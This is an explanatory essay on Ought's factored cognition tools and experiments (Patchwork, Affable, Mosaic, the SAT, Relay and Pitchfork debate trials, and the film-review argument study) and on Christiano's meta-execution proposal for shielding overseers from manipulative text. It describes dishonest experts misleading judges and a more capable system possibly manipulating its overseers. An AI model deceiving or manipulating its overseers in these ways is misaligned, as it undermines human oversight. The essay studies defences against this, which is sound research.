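This worker never sees a letter. It passes `$2`, the first letter, and `$4`, the second, to someone else to compare, and both stay locked. The remainder of the list goes to another worker, who sees "is the list `$1` sorted?" and does the same with b and c. A third worker gets the list containing only c, finds that the remainder is empty, and replies "yes".

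Two more workers compare letters, each opening both pointers and replying. Another two check whether both answers in a pair are "yes". Altogether, seven workers take 29 actions: 17 for the lists, six for comparing letters and six for combining answers.

### Using an answer before it exists

The worker in the table can ask whether `$a1` and `$a2` are both "yes" before either answer exists, because a locked pointer only has to indicate where the answer will be. Under this approach, called lazy evaluation, the worker has to wait only after typing `unlock $a3`, when Patchwork holds the next context until that answer is ready.

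Patchwork keeps track of unfinished answers by giving every piece of data an address in a central store, including answers that nobody has produced yet. The store also records who is waiting for each unfinished answer. Programmers call this kind of placeholder a promise. Other workers can include an answer's address in their own questions without knowing whether the answer exists yet.

The store is also content-addressed, meaning it looks up data by its content and keeps only one copy of identical pieces. All seven workers in the example reply "yes", but the store holds only one "yes". When a later worker gives the same reply, the store turns the placeholder for that reply into an alias for the existing copy. Ought likened the store to a web server whose data are pages that link to one another.

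Laziness can also save work. Suppose the list is b, a, c, d. The worker who checks whether `$a1` and `$a2` are both "yes" opens `$a1`, sees "no", and can reply "no" without opening `$a2`. If nobody has started checking the rest of the list, nobody needs to. Ought had suggested delaying sub-tasks in this way to reduce human work. The saving is larger when the unopened answer would have taken a large tree of workers to produce.

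The disadvantage is that a worker can build on an answer that never arrives. A malformed question may have no answer, or the workers may run out of budget. In Ought's example, a worker receives the question "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?" The person who asked for the missing number had already moved on and couldn't deal with the failure.

Ought considered two ideas that Patchwork did not implement. The first was to give each sub-question two possible next contexts, one for success and one for failure. The program would start with the more likely context and go back if that proved wrong, discarding any work that depended on it. Computer processors do something similar when they predict which instructions a program will need next. The second idea was to guess the form of a reply, such as "The answer is #1", before anyone had worked out what #1 was.

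### Reusing a worker's decisions

Patchwork's scheduler, the part of the program that selects which context to show next, also records what the user did in each context. If the same context comes up again, the scheduler repeats the action automatically. In the example, the second worker sees exactly what the first one saw at all seven steps, because the letters are still locked, so the program can do that worker's entire job. A person has to choose only 16 of the 29 actions.

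If someone then asks about the list a, b, c, d, the full computation takes 42 actions, but only two are new, both taken by the worker who compares c with d. 718 decisions are enough to cover every list of lowercase letters, however long. Comparing letters takes 703 of them: one for the opening context, 26 for the contexts that show the first letter, and 676 for the possible pairs. The other 15 are for handling the lists and combining the answers.

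The saving depends on when workers open pointers. Ought's general rule was that an action chosen without opening a pointer works for any value that might be behind it. If the first worker had opened `$2` immediately and seen an `a`, all the later decisions in that workspace would apply only to lists that begin with `a`. The workers would then need a separate set of decisions for each letter, although none of the decisions depends on the letter.

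This rule also matters for security. If the same action works for every value behind a pointer, an attacker can't change it by putting text there, but could still influence the decision through something visible, such as the wording of the question. Ought wanted to save human work, but the decisions that are easiest to reuse are also the ones that hidden text can't manipulate.

To reuse decisions, Ought had to assume that the worker is a pure function of the context, meaning that the same screen always leads to the same action. People aren't this consistent. Someone who has just seen a misleading question may be more careful with the next one, and someone who is tired in the afternoon may choose differently than they would have in the morning. Ought planned to show each workspace to a different person for a short time, partly to stop workers from building up knowledge that the record doesn't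 contain.

The assumption also makes mistakes more serious. The program repeats a worker's careless decision every time the context recurs, and none of Patchwork's four actions corrects it. Always repeating the first worker's choice also rules out the random wording that Christiano wanted as a defence against magic phrases.

Exact matching also misses many contexts that people would treat alike. "Is this list sorted?" and "Is this list in order?" are worded differently, so a decision about one doesn't help with the other. Ought hoped that machine learning could eventually recognise such pairs, or decide when to hide a value behind a pointer. Such a system would have to detect when its output was uncertain, because errors accumulate.

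Ought concluded that software would have to handle entire branches of the tree with no person involved. Automating most of the actions would not be enough, because some methods, such as interpreting every possible phrase in a paragraph, take a number of steps that grows exponentially. If software handled 90% of the steps, the remaining 10% would grow just as fast.

### Why budgets spoil the cache

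Patchwork had no budgets, so automated workers could in principle ask one another questions forever. Ought added an explicit check for such loops, but thought a budget that shrinks at every step would be cleaner. But a budget displayed in the workspace becomes part of the context.

Suppose the worker who checks a, b, c starts with 1,000,000 operations and has 999,990 left to pass on. The next worker sees "is the list `$1` sorted?" with a different number beside it. The cache, the program's store of past decisions, has no exact match for this context, so a person has to make all seven decisions again. The decisions will almost certainly be the same, because having ten fewer operations out of a million wouldn't change how anyone checks a short list.

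Ought proposed three fixes. The simplest was to round the displayed budget to the nearest power of ten, as Christiano had done in some of his programs. Both workers would then see 1,000,000. With budgets of up to a billion, rounding leaves about ten versions of a context instead of a billion, though workers know their budgets only roughly.

Another option was to put the budget behind a pointer. A worker who doesn't care about the budget can leave it locked, and the decision will then apply to any budget. Otherwise, the worker can ask "What is the nearest power of 10 for budget #b?", and only the contexts that follow will differ.

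Ought's last suggestion was to replace the cache with a system that predicts what a worker would do and treats similar contexts alike. This system could ignore a small difference in budget without anyone having to hide or round the number, but it could also ignore a difference that matters.

### Affable and the lambda calculus

Affable, written in Haskell by Derek Elkins, succeeded Patchwork in late 2018. It has a similar command line and stores everything in an SQL database that other programs can read. *Foundations*, part of Ought's progress update for the end of that year, describes Affable as in effect an interpreter for a simple programming language, with people supplying the code as it is needed. Affable can also export people's stored decisions as fairly readable Haskell code, so someone can check what the program has learned without running it on thousands of questions.

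Elkins wanted to verify that a finite number of human decisions could automate any computation. He used the lambda calculus, a language in which everything is a function. The expression λx.x, for example, is a function that returns whatever it receives. Using question-answering, he implemented the CEK machine, a standard procedure for evaluating such expressions. The machine tracks the expression it is working on, the values of the variables so far, and what remains to be done.

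He asked what two expressions evaluate to and supplied the decisions himself:

- (λx.x)(λy.y), which gives a function that returns its input another function of the same kind. The result is λy.y.
- (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), in which a function takes two inputs and returns the one it received first. The result is λw.w.

After that, Affable could evaluate every other expression in the language without any further help. Elkins confirmed this by reading the exported code.

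Two examples can be enough because every expression in the language is a variable, a function, or the application of one expression to another, and (λx.x)(λy.y) contains all three. Workers have to know which kind of expression they are dealing with and what kind of step comes next, but the parts of the expression can stay behind pointers, so a decision about how to start on an application works for an application of any size. The other example was probably needed for looking up variables. When the machine reaches x, it has stored a value for y more recently, so it has to look past that value to find the value of x.

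The later expressions included much harder computations. In the lambda calculus, people can represent the number three as a function that applies another function three times, and can build arithmetic out of such functions. Affable could raise one of these numbers to the power of another. It also correctly kept running on expressions whose evaluation never finishes.

The test showed that people can teach an entire programming language by making a few decisions on small workspaces, but Elkins already knew the procedure. With ordinary questions, new contexts may keep appearing long after the program has learned the obvious ones.

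### Pointers in Mosaic

Mosaic was the tool Ought built for experiments with several people. Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber created the first version in 2018. In its GitHub repository, oughtinc/mosaic, Ought describes it as a web app for recursive question-answering with pointers. Users create and edit a tree of questions. The web developer Zak Miller later made pointers easier to create, so that any text in square brackets automatically became available for use in other workspaces.

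Mosaic had no cache, so people checking the list a, b, c by the method above would have to take all 29 actions themselves and repeat them for the next list. Mosaic could still test whether people can split up a question, because that doesn't require automation. Miller added a scheduler and limits on time and text to make group experiments practical.

Ought came to think it had built the web app too early. Working on Patchwork had clarified the ideas behind such a system, so Ought expected to rewrite large parts of Mosaic. It thought it should perhaps have settled those ideas at the command line before building a graphical interface. At the end of 2018, it still planned to combine Mosaic and Affable in a single app.

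### Could workers open whatever they liked?

In Patchwork, `unlock` works on any pointer in the context. A worker may have to wait for the answer, but Ought described no rule for refusing the request and no limit on how many pointers a worker could open. A worker whose `$1` pointed to a book could open one page after another until the whole book was on the screen.

In early internal experiments, Ought asked participants not to open too many pointers, but it soon dropped this instruction to make taking part simpler. Participants could then do whatever Mosaic allowed. Mosaic enforced a limit on the number of characters going into and out of a workspace, but this restricted the amount of text, not its content. A short harmful sentence would fit within any limit that left room for a useful question.

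Ought knew that pointers could improve security. In describing meta-execution, it mentioned that a group may be able to analyse data piece by piece when reading it whole would make a person malfunction. In its 2018 talk, it also said that keeping questions and answers short reduces one class of security vulnerabilities. But its stated reasons for building pointers into its tools were the size of the data, lazy evaluation and the reuse of decisions. None of these requires preventing workers from opening pointers. Reuse works as long as workers usually leave irrelevant data unopened, and a worker who opens too much only makes the program less efficient.

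One unnecessary `unlock` could be enough to corrupt a worker, and Patchwork would make that unlock hard to identify afterwards. Workers could pass around pointers to old workspaces, such as `$w1`, and examine the questions and notes in them. But unlocking a pointer changes only the current view, not the workspace, so old workspaces contain no record of who opened what. If a worker gave a strange reply, others could see which pointers had been available but not which ones the worker had read. Ought called this a weak form of reflection. Fixing it would require giving workers access to the full history of contexts, which Ought left for later.

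### Why Ought postponed meta-execution

Ought's *Networks of Workspaces* sets out a three-stage plan for a practical system. The first stage would combine sub-questions, pointers and workspaces that people can keep editing, probably with a cache. The second would let the system talk to a user, and the third would add reflection. Ought said it might want meta-execution "in the long run".

Ought's main objection was how much work people would have to do before meta-execution could do anything on its own. Until the program had seen enough contexts to take over, choosing each ordinary action would take a whole group of people.

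The inner group also uses the same questions and pointers as the outer one. If workers couldn't yet answer ordinary questions this way, they would do no better when asked what another worker should type. Ought thought it would be easier to improve the basic system on practical tasks. It could switch to meta-execution later by replacing the person who chooses each action with a group, so it didn't expect to lose much by waiting.

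It did identify one important benefit for automation. With a cache alone, a person has to handle every new context. Suppose the program has learned to sort lowercase letters, and a list contains é. The worker who compares letters now faces a context that the 718 stored decisions don't cover. Under meta-execution, that context would go behind a pointer, and the inner group would start with "What action should we take in context #1?", which the program has handled many times. The workers could take the context apart with steps already in the cache. If these steps included a way to look up an unfamiliar letter, the program could choose the outer worker's action without asking anyone.

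Ought's view that little would be lost by waiting makes sense if the aim is to test whether people can solve problems in pieces. The delay mattered more for security, because it left Ought without a tool that hid the question itself from the first worker. At the end of 2018, Ought planned to combine reflection, laziness, distillation, speculative execution and scheduling in one prototype, but the plan didn't list meta-execution. Its later projects include ICE, a tool for inspecting programs that split a task into many calls to a language model.

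## How well did people reason in pieces when they tried it?

People can test meta-execution without a powerful AI system by acting as the workers themselves. Christiano had already done this by the time he made his security argument in October 2016. He had spent a while the previous summer experimenting with dwimmer, his command-line program. This made him significantly more optimistic about the kinds of claims in that argument, for example that people can process a sentence or weigh an argument without any one of them reading all of it. Afterward he was ambivalent about whether dwimmer was a practical way to automate programming in the short term, but he still thought it was one of the more promising AI projects he had seen.

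He gave no figures, so this is one person's impression of his own program. The trials resembled meta-execution in one way, because a dwimmer user routinely passes on data without looking at it. In one example from Christiano's instructions, the user asks a helper "how reliable is that answer?" But one person played every worker, so someone who had just looked at a list in one workspace would still remember it in the next, where the screen shows only the pointer #1. They may also choose good sub-questions only because they know the whole task.

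Ought's first trials had the same weakness. By July 2018, Ought had run only informal experiments with single users. It planned sessions with about five people to learn how much harder the work gets with "true isolation", when each workspace goes to someone who hasn't seen the others. A human manager was going to hand out the workspaces, but managing turned out to be harder than Ought expected, so it had software assign the work instead.

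### Reading comprehension in 90-second pieces

In November and December 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with Mosaic, its web app for splitting up questions. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that works on AI alignment) and similar organisations. Between them, the participants spent about 50 hours, including time for discussing strategy. In all but one session, they answered reading comprehension questions about passages of several hundred words from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Each participant saw one workspace at a time, and their combined sub-questions formed a tree under each SAT question. In the second session, the group worked on five SAT questions.

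All but the last session had a time limit, generally 90 seconds per workspace. Time also served as a budget, which workers could share with the people who answered their sub-questions. People read about 350 words in 90 seconds at an ordinary speed, so the limit kept participants from reading a passage and thinking it over, but they could still open a large part of it. Ought found that the time limit made people frantic, which may have made the problem harder than necessary. Ought came to prefer limits on text, such as 400 characters read or written per workspace, which leave people time to think.

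Even 400 characters, or about 70 words, is a lot by the standards of the security argument. That is about 400 bits by Shannon's estimate, and Christiano considered even 100 bits unsafe.

The groups needed at least one to two hours for questions that one person can answer in five to ten minutes, so they finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. It was also confident that participants could learn to answer SAT questions reliably, given more practice and more time per question, but this is a prediction, because most of the trees were unfinished when the hour ended. Overall, Ought found factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and suspected that the sessions hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem.

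Some of the difficulty came from coordination. Participants had to decide, for example, whether to use all the time assigned to their part of the tree or return what they couldn't use well. They wrote down proposed norms but were not following them consistently by the end of the year.

To save time, Ought introduced "oracles", participants with unlimited budgets and all the background information. An oracle directly answers sub-questions that people could clearly answer by splitting them up, so the other participants can work on the more informative ones. Oracles are a sensible way to study whether a task can be split, but they would undo the protection that meta-execution is meant to provide. If someone had written the passage to corrupt its readers, the oracle would read all of it and send answers to workers throughout the tree.

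Ought also didn't limit which pointers people opened. To keep things simple for participants, it had replaced its early rule against opening too many with "no holds barred". A rule against opening "too many" is vague and hard to follow anyway, because a participant who wants the right answer always has a reason to open one more. The SAT results show that people who each have little context can make slow progress on a passage that is safe to read. They can't show how well people reason about text they haven't read, because Ought didn't say how many pointers people opened in those sessions.

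### Ten minutes each, in sequence

Ought ran another experiment, Relay, from September to November 2018 to see what people would do without an enforced tree of questions. Ben Goldhaber, who led it, gave participants puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that require both mathematical insight and a working program. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each participant worked for ten minutes in a shared document and code editor, then passed both on to the next person.

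Ought counted 98 sign-ups and 281 attempts on 40 problems, totaling about 47 hours. Participants solved four of the problems. This is weaker evidence against splitting up work than it seems, because a typical player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and the average problem received only 70 minutes, divided among seven attempts. Only 25 problems had at least five attempts. Some participants couldn't have solved the problems under any conditions, and Ought didn't run a rigorous comparison with people working alone.

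One player later recalled opening ten-page documents that had no clear next step and could take their whole ten-minute turn to read. The same player felt most useful when an earlier participant had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which any programmer can do without understanding the puzzle. Ought likewise found that it helped to spend part of a turn simplifying the notes for the next person and listing the next tasks.

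In the longest chain, 41 players worked on one problem for ten minutes each, nearly seven hours in total. A mistake in a single line of code was still there when the last player finished. Ten minutes wasn't long enough to find it in such a large program, and each player had to build on whatever the previous ones had left.

Relay limited each player's time but didn't use closed pointers. Every player could read the original problem and all the notes, so a harmful sentence near the start could have reached every later player.

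### Judging answers instead of writing them

In March 2019, Ought switched from what it called factored generation, in which participants produce answers, to factored evaluation, in which they evaluate answers from experts. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the example of a question about the nouns in a sentence. Participants would previously have split up the job of listing the nouns, but after the change they would decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer.

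One reason for the change was that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a completed Sudoku. If an expert or an AI system can already produce good answers, people don't need to split up the task to produce them themselves, as long as they can tell which answers are good. Comparing answers also suits training better, because an example of a good answer doesn't by itself define how much worse a different answer is.

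The other reason was the size of the trees. Ought had found that any interesting task needed an enormous number of workers. Oracles could replace most of the branches, but someone then had to choose which branches to explore in full. An adversary who wins by finding a branch where the splitting fails would make the most revealing choice. This setup is already close to one in which a judge has to choose between an honest and a dishonest expert.

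Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, said the earlier sessions were meant to get feedback on the setup rather than collect data, and that the setup had changed a lot from week to week. He thought it would have been a mistake to stop refining it and run any of those versions on a larger scale.

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a talk from June 2019, explains factored evaluation using Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice. Two experts have read the Wikipedia article and give opposite answers to the question of whether the plan could have worked. The judge has never heard of the project and isn't allowed to read the article, but can ask sub-questions such as "What is the best argument that the first answer is better than the second?" and "How strong is that argument?"

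The experts then give competing answers to the sub-question, and a new judge, who sees only that sub-question and those answers, has to choose between them. This judge can ask further sub-questions, and so on until a judge can choose without asking anything.

In the version that Ought ran for most of 2019, the text was an album review from the music website Pitchfork. Each judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. One expert was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a wrong but plausible answer. Neither could lie about what the review said or where in it a quotation came from. By October, more than 60 people were spending over 150 hours a week on these experiments.

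Ought hadn't yet shown that the method worked reliably. It had expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but many of the strategies depended on the rules of the game or on the peculiarities of album reviews. One of the more general strategies was to split each answer into separate claims and have the experts give evidence for each. Another, from Christiano and William Saunders, was to always start by asking the experts how to choose between the answers, and then follow that procedure. This resembles meta-execution, which also begins with how to respond rather than with the content, but here the dishonest expert could propose a procedure too. Ought thought that none of the strategies was enough on its own.

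The trees were still too large. If every judge asks six questions, three further levels of judging need 258 more judges. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked on one tree for over two months and completed 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions without reaching a final answer. Ought responded with a variant in which the two experts agree to follow only one branch, and each concedes to the other on the rest. The dishonest expert also sometimes won because a judge had misread something, so Ought began to look at having several people do the same job and vote.

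Of Ought's experiments, this one came closest to including a manipulator. A dishonest expert tried to mislead judges who were allowed to read very little, and no judge saw the whole review. But the expert wrote some of the text the judges did read. An expert who knew a sentence that corrupts its readers could have put it in an answer, and 650 characters would have been enough to fit it.

### One step of an argument at a time

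After the Pitchfork games, Ought decided to develop strategies itself and test them on small trees first. In January 2020 it published one such study, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which examined whether people who each see only one step can tell a good argument from a bad one.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." Experts used only claims they were at least 90% sure about, whether they believed them true or false. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, from subclaims and quotations from the review. A second expert chose other quotations to undermine each step. Judges who hadn't read the review saw one step without the others and estimated how likely it was to hold. A judge might see a subclaim with quotations for and against it, or the main claim with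 its subclaims and an instruction to assume they were all true.

The group accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed. Ought produced 51 arguments, each in three versions, and limited most of its analysis to the 49 for which at least four people had judged every step. Those 49 received 2,722 judgments.

| Depth | What a judge saw | Average number of steps | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
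|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 1 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | The claim, with quotations for and against | 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | The claim with its subclaims, or one subclaim with its quotations, plus rebuttals | 4.2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

A group that rejected every claim would have scored 51%, so the judges at depth 0 did no better than chance. The arguments helped, but it isn't clear that splitting them into more steps did. The group classified 34 of 49 claims correctly at depth 2 and 33 of 51 at depth 1, and Ought didn't claim that the difference was significant.

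The percentages also depend heavily on two settings that Ought chose after seeing the data. One is which judge's estimate counts for each step, from the most sceptical to the most trusting, and the other is how high that estimate must be for the step to pass. For each depth, Ought picked the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. At depth 2, the best choice was in effect to use the most sceptical judge's estimate and pass the step if it was above 23%. With the middle estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%.

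The settings mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false, so averaging the judgments would have let more false claims through. Any plan that relies on voting to correct individual mistakes has this problem, because voting doesn't remove a bias that most voters share.

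Ought looked at individual errors using more lenient settings than the ones behind the depth 2 figures in the table. Nine false claims passed. In eight cases, the judges failed to notice that the evidence didn't cover part of the claim. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but the reviewer wanted people to see its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could answer only with quotations, so they couldn't point out the gap.

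Judges made other errors because the evidence that would have corrected them was scattered. One false claim was that a film was about a group of high-school activists, and it was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which was clear from details throughout the review, such as a mention that one had graduated from college. But experts could quote only about 200 characters at a time from a review of perhaps 5,000, and no single quotation was enough to correct the impression.

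The conspiracy arguments that used only accurate facts posed the same difficulty. The quotations in the high-school example were genuine, and a judge who saw only them had no good reason to object. Ought suggested letting the second expert reply with explanations as well as quotations, but hadn't tried it.

The group also rejected 12 true claims, half of them because the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For instance, a reviewer may convey over a whole paragraph that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence.

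Ought listed many limitations. Employees who knew the purpose of the study wrote the arguments, and they chose claims that suited arguments of this size. Some judges weren't fully isolated because they saw several steps of the same argument. Ought asked judges to report this and excluded the judgments of those who did. Judges assessing the main claim could see up to 600 characters at depth 2 but only 400 at depth 1, which makes the small difference in accuracy even harder to interpret. The instructions also changed slightly during the study.

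In pointer terms, a judge of the main claim had to decide whether #3 follows from #1 and #2 with all three open. The judge couldn't open the evidence behind #1 and #2. This was stricter than Mosaic's "no holds barred" rule and tested one level of real indirection. But an expert who had read the whole review had already chosen what to hide from the judges and how to divide the argument, and meta-execution has no such expert.

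### Why Ought stopped

Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to Elicit, which was first a tool for making forecasts and later an assistant for finding and summarising research. The timing is a little surprising because Ought had set a goal at the end of 2018 of being able to gather substantial evidence on factored cognition, and in October 2019 it considered that goal met. The film-review study, which Ought called exploratory, is the last report on human experiments in its list of work on factored cognition. The next items are tools for language models from September 2022.

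Evans (2020) summarised the study on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later asked there whether this was the final update, since the results didn't seem very conclusive and Ought had talked about further experiments. He also asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes of this kind, but got no reply.

Ought explained parts of the decision in *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020). It states that human work is too expensive for making good reasoning available to everyone, which is not specifically a claim about the cost of the experiments. Published nine months after the film-review study, it also calls factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate "yet unproven" and describes forecasting as a place to try out such methods.

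Ought gave its fullest explanation in an online question-and-answer session in August 2022. It said that choosing a task had been about as hard as choosing a method or carrying it out correctly. It could have used essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts, and when an experiment failed, it was hard to tell whether the method was at fault or a simpler task would have been a better test. The findings also seemed brittle and unlikely to hold up in real use. Having a product with users made it easier to see which research would be useful, and the team liked building things.

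Stuhlmüller described the later work as a natural continuation of the human studies, since language models could now do what participants had done. Elicit splits a scientific question into steps such as finding relevant papers and answering the question from each abstract.

None of this shows that people can't reason in pieces. One forum commenter thought that Ought had deliberately chosen ambitious tasks, where success would support a case for safety but failure wouldn't show that factored cognition can't work. The commenter didn't expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises in pieces without extra help, such as software that reuses their decisions. Ought had built that kind of automation into Patchwork and Affable, but it ran the group experiments on Mosaic and Relay, which had none. The slow progress is therefore better evidence about small groups working by hand than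 about the large automated trees that Christiano had in mind.

### Which text the experiments hid

Ought tested whether people can work with little context. Time limits, character limits and single-step judging all reduced what each person knew, and people could still do some useful work, though slowly and with many mistakes. Protection from a manipulator depends on what a person is prevented from reading. In this respect, the experiments with dishonest experts were nearly the reverse of meta-execution, because Ought hid an ordinary review from the judges and had them read text from the experts, one of whom might be trying to mislead them.

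Under meta-execution, the judge would see a pointer to the dishonest expert's answer instead of its text. In the Habakkuk example, the judge might see only "Is #1 a better answer than #2?" and ask someone else whether #1 gives any evidence about the strength of frozen wood pulp. The expert would still control the answer, but other workers would decide how to describe it to the judge.

A later experiment at New York University followed the same pattern as Ought's. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes how researchers hired half of the university's debate team to argue over questions about a story that the judge hadn't read. The debaters could use verified quotations from the story. For comparison, other judges heard from a single consultant who had a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. Guessing would be right half the time in either case. According to slides from *alignment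 workshop 2023*, debate did significantly better than consultancy, and the debates were 68% as long.

The result suggests that an opponent helps a judge resist a misleading case. It doesn't show whether hiding the case from the judge would help, because the judges read what the debaters wrote. They also saw the entire debate, whereas each of Ought's judges saw only one part of an argument.

Christiano proposed two experiments in 2016 that would address the question more directly. One would have people judge arguments through pointers, and the other would try to keep a planted idea out of a person's sight. Any harmless idea could stand in for an attack in the second experiment, and the researchers would only have to check whether it appeared in a workspace. Nobody appears to have published results from either experiment.

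## Which abilities are lost, and can the system do without them?

Ought's participants worked slowly, but more practice, more time or software that reused their decisions might have helped. Wei Dai's objection to Christiano's approach, which used translation as its example, is about skills that none of these changes would help with, because the people who have them can't apply them piece by piece.

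Translators usually learn to handle new sentences by seeing many sentences together with their translations, and they often can't explain how they do it. In Christiano's general statement of the problem, someone who has seen many pairs of x and f(x), such as English phrases and their French versions, can learn to predict f(x) for a new x. But they may be able to use that knowledge only by looking at the whole of x and seeing what comes to mind. If so, they can't divide the job among several people.

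The French sentence "Elle m'a posé un lapin" translates word for word as roughly "She put a rabbit on me", but a French speaker knows immediately that she didn't turn up for a date. Under meta-execution, one worker sees "lapin" and reports a rabbit, while another sees "posé" and reports that someone put something somewhere. They can still find the right meaning if someone thinks to look the phrase up in a dictionary of idioms. But a dictionary won't help them decide whether the speaker is hurt or amused, which a translator may pick up from the sentence as a whole.

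### Accepting the loss

Christiano's reply was to go on splitting tasks anyway and accept that the group will lose some abilities. If no translator looks at the entire sentence, the translation will get worse. After enough rounds of amplification, the agent may know no French at all, and have nothing better to suggest than consulting a dictionary. He described the result as an impoverished overseer, who can respond only to the billion most common queries. (That is ten times the number he felt fairly safe with.)

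The group probably can't keep a translator's feel for a sentence and still be protected from attacks. That feel is a reaction to the whole text, and an attack works by provoking a reaction that the reader can't examine.

An agent that knows no French can still ask someone who does. Christiano hoped that the agent would learn a good policy for using the information around it, including human expertise. For example, the group could send a sentence to a translator outside the group and keep the translation behind a pointer. If the sentence corrupted the translator, the group would get a bad and perhaps dangerous translation, but the translator wouldn't be making the group's decisions. The agent could also store what it learned about French in its state. Christiano thought this state could be as expressive as anything the agent might otherwise have learned, so the agent could use French even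 if the overseer didn't know it.

The group still has to weigh the benefits of outside help against the risks. Christiano acknowledged that this leaves the problem unsolved, but he thought it might at least separate the problem from training the agent. The separation works well for translation, because translators exist and the group can compare several of them, but less well for judging an argument from a more capable system. An outside expert who reads the whole argument is in the same position as the original overseer, and the group then has to decide how much weight to give a verdict that may result from manipulation.

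### A small core of reasoning

Whether the group can do without French depends on what the impoverished overseer can still do. Christiano asked whether this overseer is universal, meaning that enough copies, suitably combined, could reach any level of ability rather than getting stuck at some level. Universality is more demanding than being able to run any program, because the group also has to come up with the programs. It doesn't require the group to know everything, and Christiano expected that the group would always lack the knowledge to solve some problems, including some that individual people can solve.

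If the overseer is universal, a lookup table of its responses to all sufficiently simple questions would be enough for arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour, provided a computer consulted it enough times. Christiano called this set of simple questions a core for reasoning. If people are universal at all, a core must exist, because the set of all questions a person could put into words in a lifetime would be one. But that set is far too large to check for attacks. He thought researchers would need to understand intelligence better than they do to find a small core.

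He saw this as a natural problem for philosophically minded researchers, such as those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He thought that if their style of research proved useful, it would most likely be by finding an explicit core rather than a full recipe for building an AI system. He expected the core to be more like a method for answering questions, such as how a rational agent should make decisions, than a set of answers. He and Dai call this subject metaphilosophy.

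Christiano estimated that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it would use an explicit core that people understand, and a 50% chance that it would use a messy core learned from people. An explicit core would make amplification much easier to analyse, and might make it easier to verify that a trained model behaves as intended.

William Saunders concluded in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that, with low-bandwidth overseers, people have to understand metaphilosophy well enough to write it down as small steps before they can use the method. They can postpone some of this work if the overseers are high-bandwidth. A competent person who reads a good summary of a decision may choose sensibly without any theory of decisions, at least in ordinary cases.

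Another forum commenter doubted that anyone could write such a method down safely. Instructions for people would be written in imprecise natural language and followed by people with unknown weaknesses. Nobody is close to knowing how to write the method as a set of algorithms in a formal language, with rules for translating philosophical arguments into that language.

### Writing down what a phrase means

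Christiano thought that people could split up more tasks than the translation example suggests. In the discussion with Dai, he proposed translating in two stages, from the source text to a representation of its meaning, then from that representation to the target text. The representation would become richer with further amplification and eventually include connotations.

To find the meaning of a phrase, a worker could ask whether it is likely to be an idiom, or whether a rule of grammar could have produced it. Other workers could search a database for sentences with similar constructions and check whether a proposed meaning fits them. They might do this by asking what the most surprising consequences would be if the phrase had that meaning. By asking these questions, workers would probably notice the idiom in the French rabbit example.

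Dai asked for instructions that a person in the worker's position could follow. One of Christiano's examples was an instruction to list the most plausible meanings of an expression, such as "something you design for the present". His sample answer was a single message with other messages nested inside it. The table separates the layers and simplifies the wording. T stands for the thing and P for the person.

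| Pointer | Message | Part of the phrase it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| #1 | An expression that refers to T, and whose use implies #2 | The whole phrase |
| #2 | There is some P for whom #3 and #4 are true | |
| #3 | The speaker is addressing P | "you" |
| #4 | P regularly does #5 | The present tense of "design" |
| #5 | Design T for the purpose #6 | "design … for" |
| #6 | Being used at the time #7 | |
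| #7 | The time when #5 happens | "the present" |

A worker who needs to know whether the phrase is about the listener can open #3 and leave the rest closed. Another can compare the time of design with the time of use without learning what was designed. But the worker who wrote the answer had to read all six words of the phrase, which is about as much connected text as the smaller of Christiano's two input sets allows. Reading less could have changed the answer, because "the present" can also mean a gift, and a worker who saw only those words could not tell which meaning was intended.

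Once workers have represented the parts of a sentence, they can combine them without reading their contents. Christiano illustrated this with a sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. One worker reports that the first half is a noun phrase that implies #1 and refers to #2. Another reports that the second half is a verb phrase that implies #3 and describes its subject as having property #4. A third worker can then conclude that the sentence implies #1 and #3 and that #2 has property #4, without learning that the sentence is about children.

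Grammar therefore seems to survive the indirection fairly well, though choosing between plausible meanings looks harder.

Christiano said that his optimism came from playing a game in which someone names a task that seems hard to split and he suggests a way to split it. It seemed to him very hard to get stuck. Dai wasn't ready to play, because he first wanted to see one complete path from a task down to its smallest question, including everything each worker would see. The game has a weakness as evidence, because each suggestion creates new sub-tasks that may be just as hard to split. Christiano admitted that the trees of sub-tasks quickly become too large to write out.

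The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had a similar complaint about Christiano's approach as a whole. In a summary that MIRI published in 2018, he wrote that Christiano's replies seemed to answer individual objections while making other difficulties worse. He couldn't see any single concrete set-up in which the whole scheme worked.

### From a cat to a pixel

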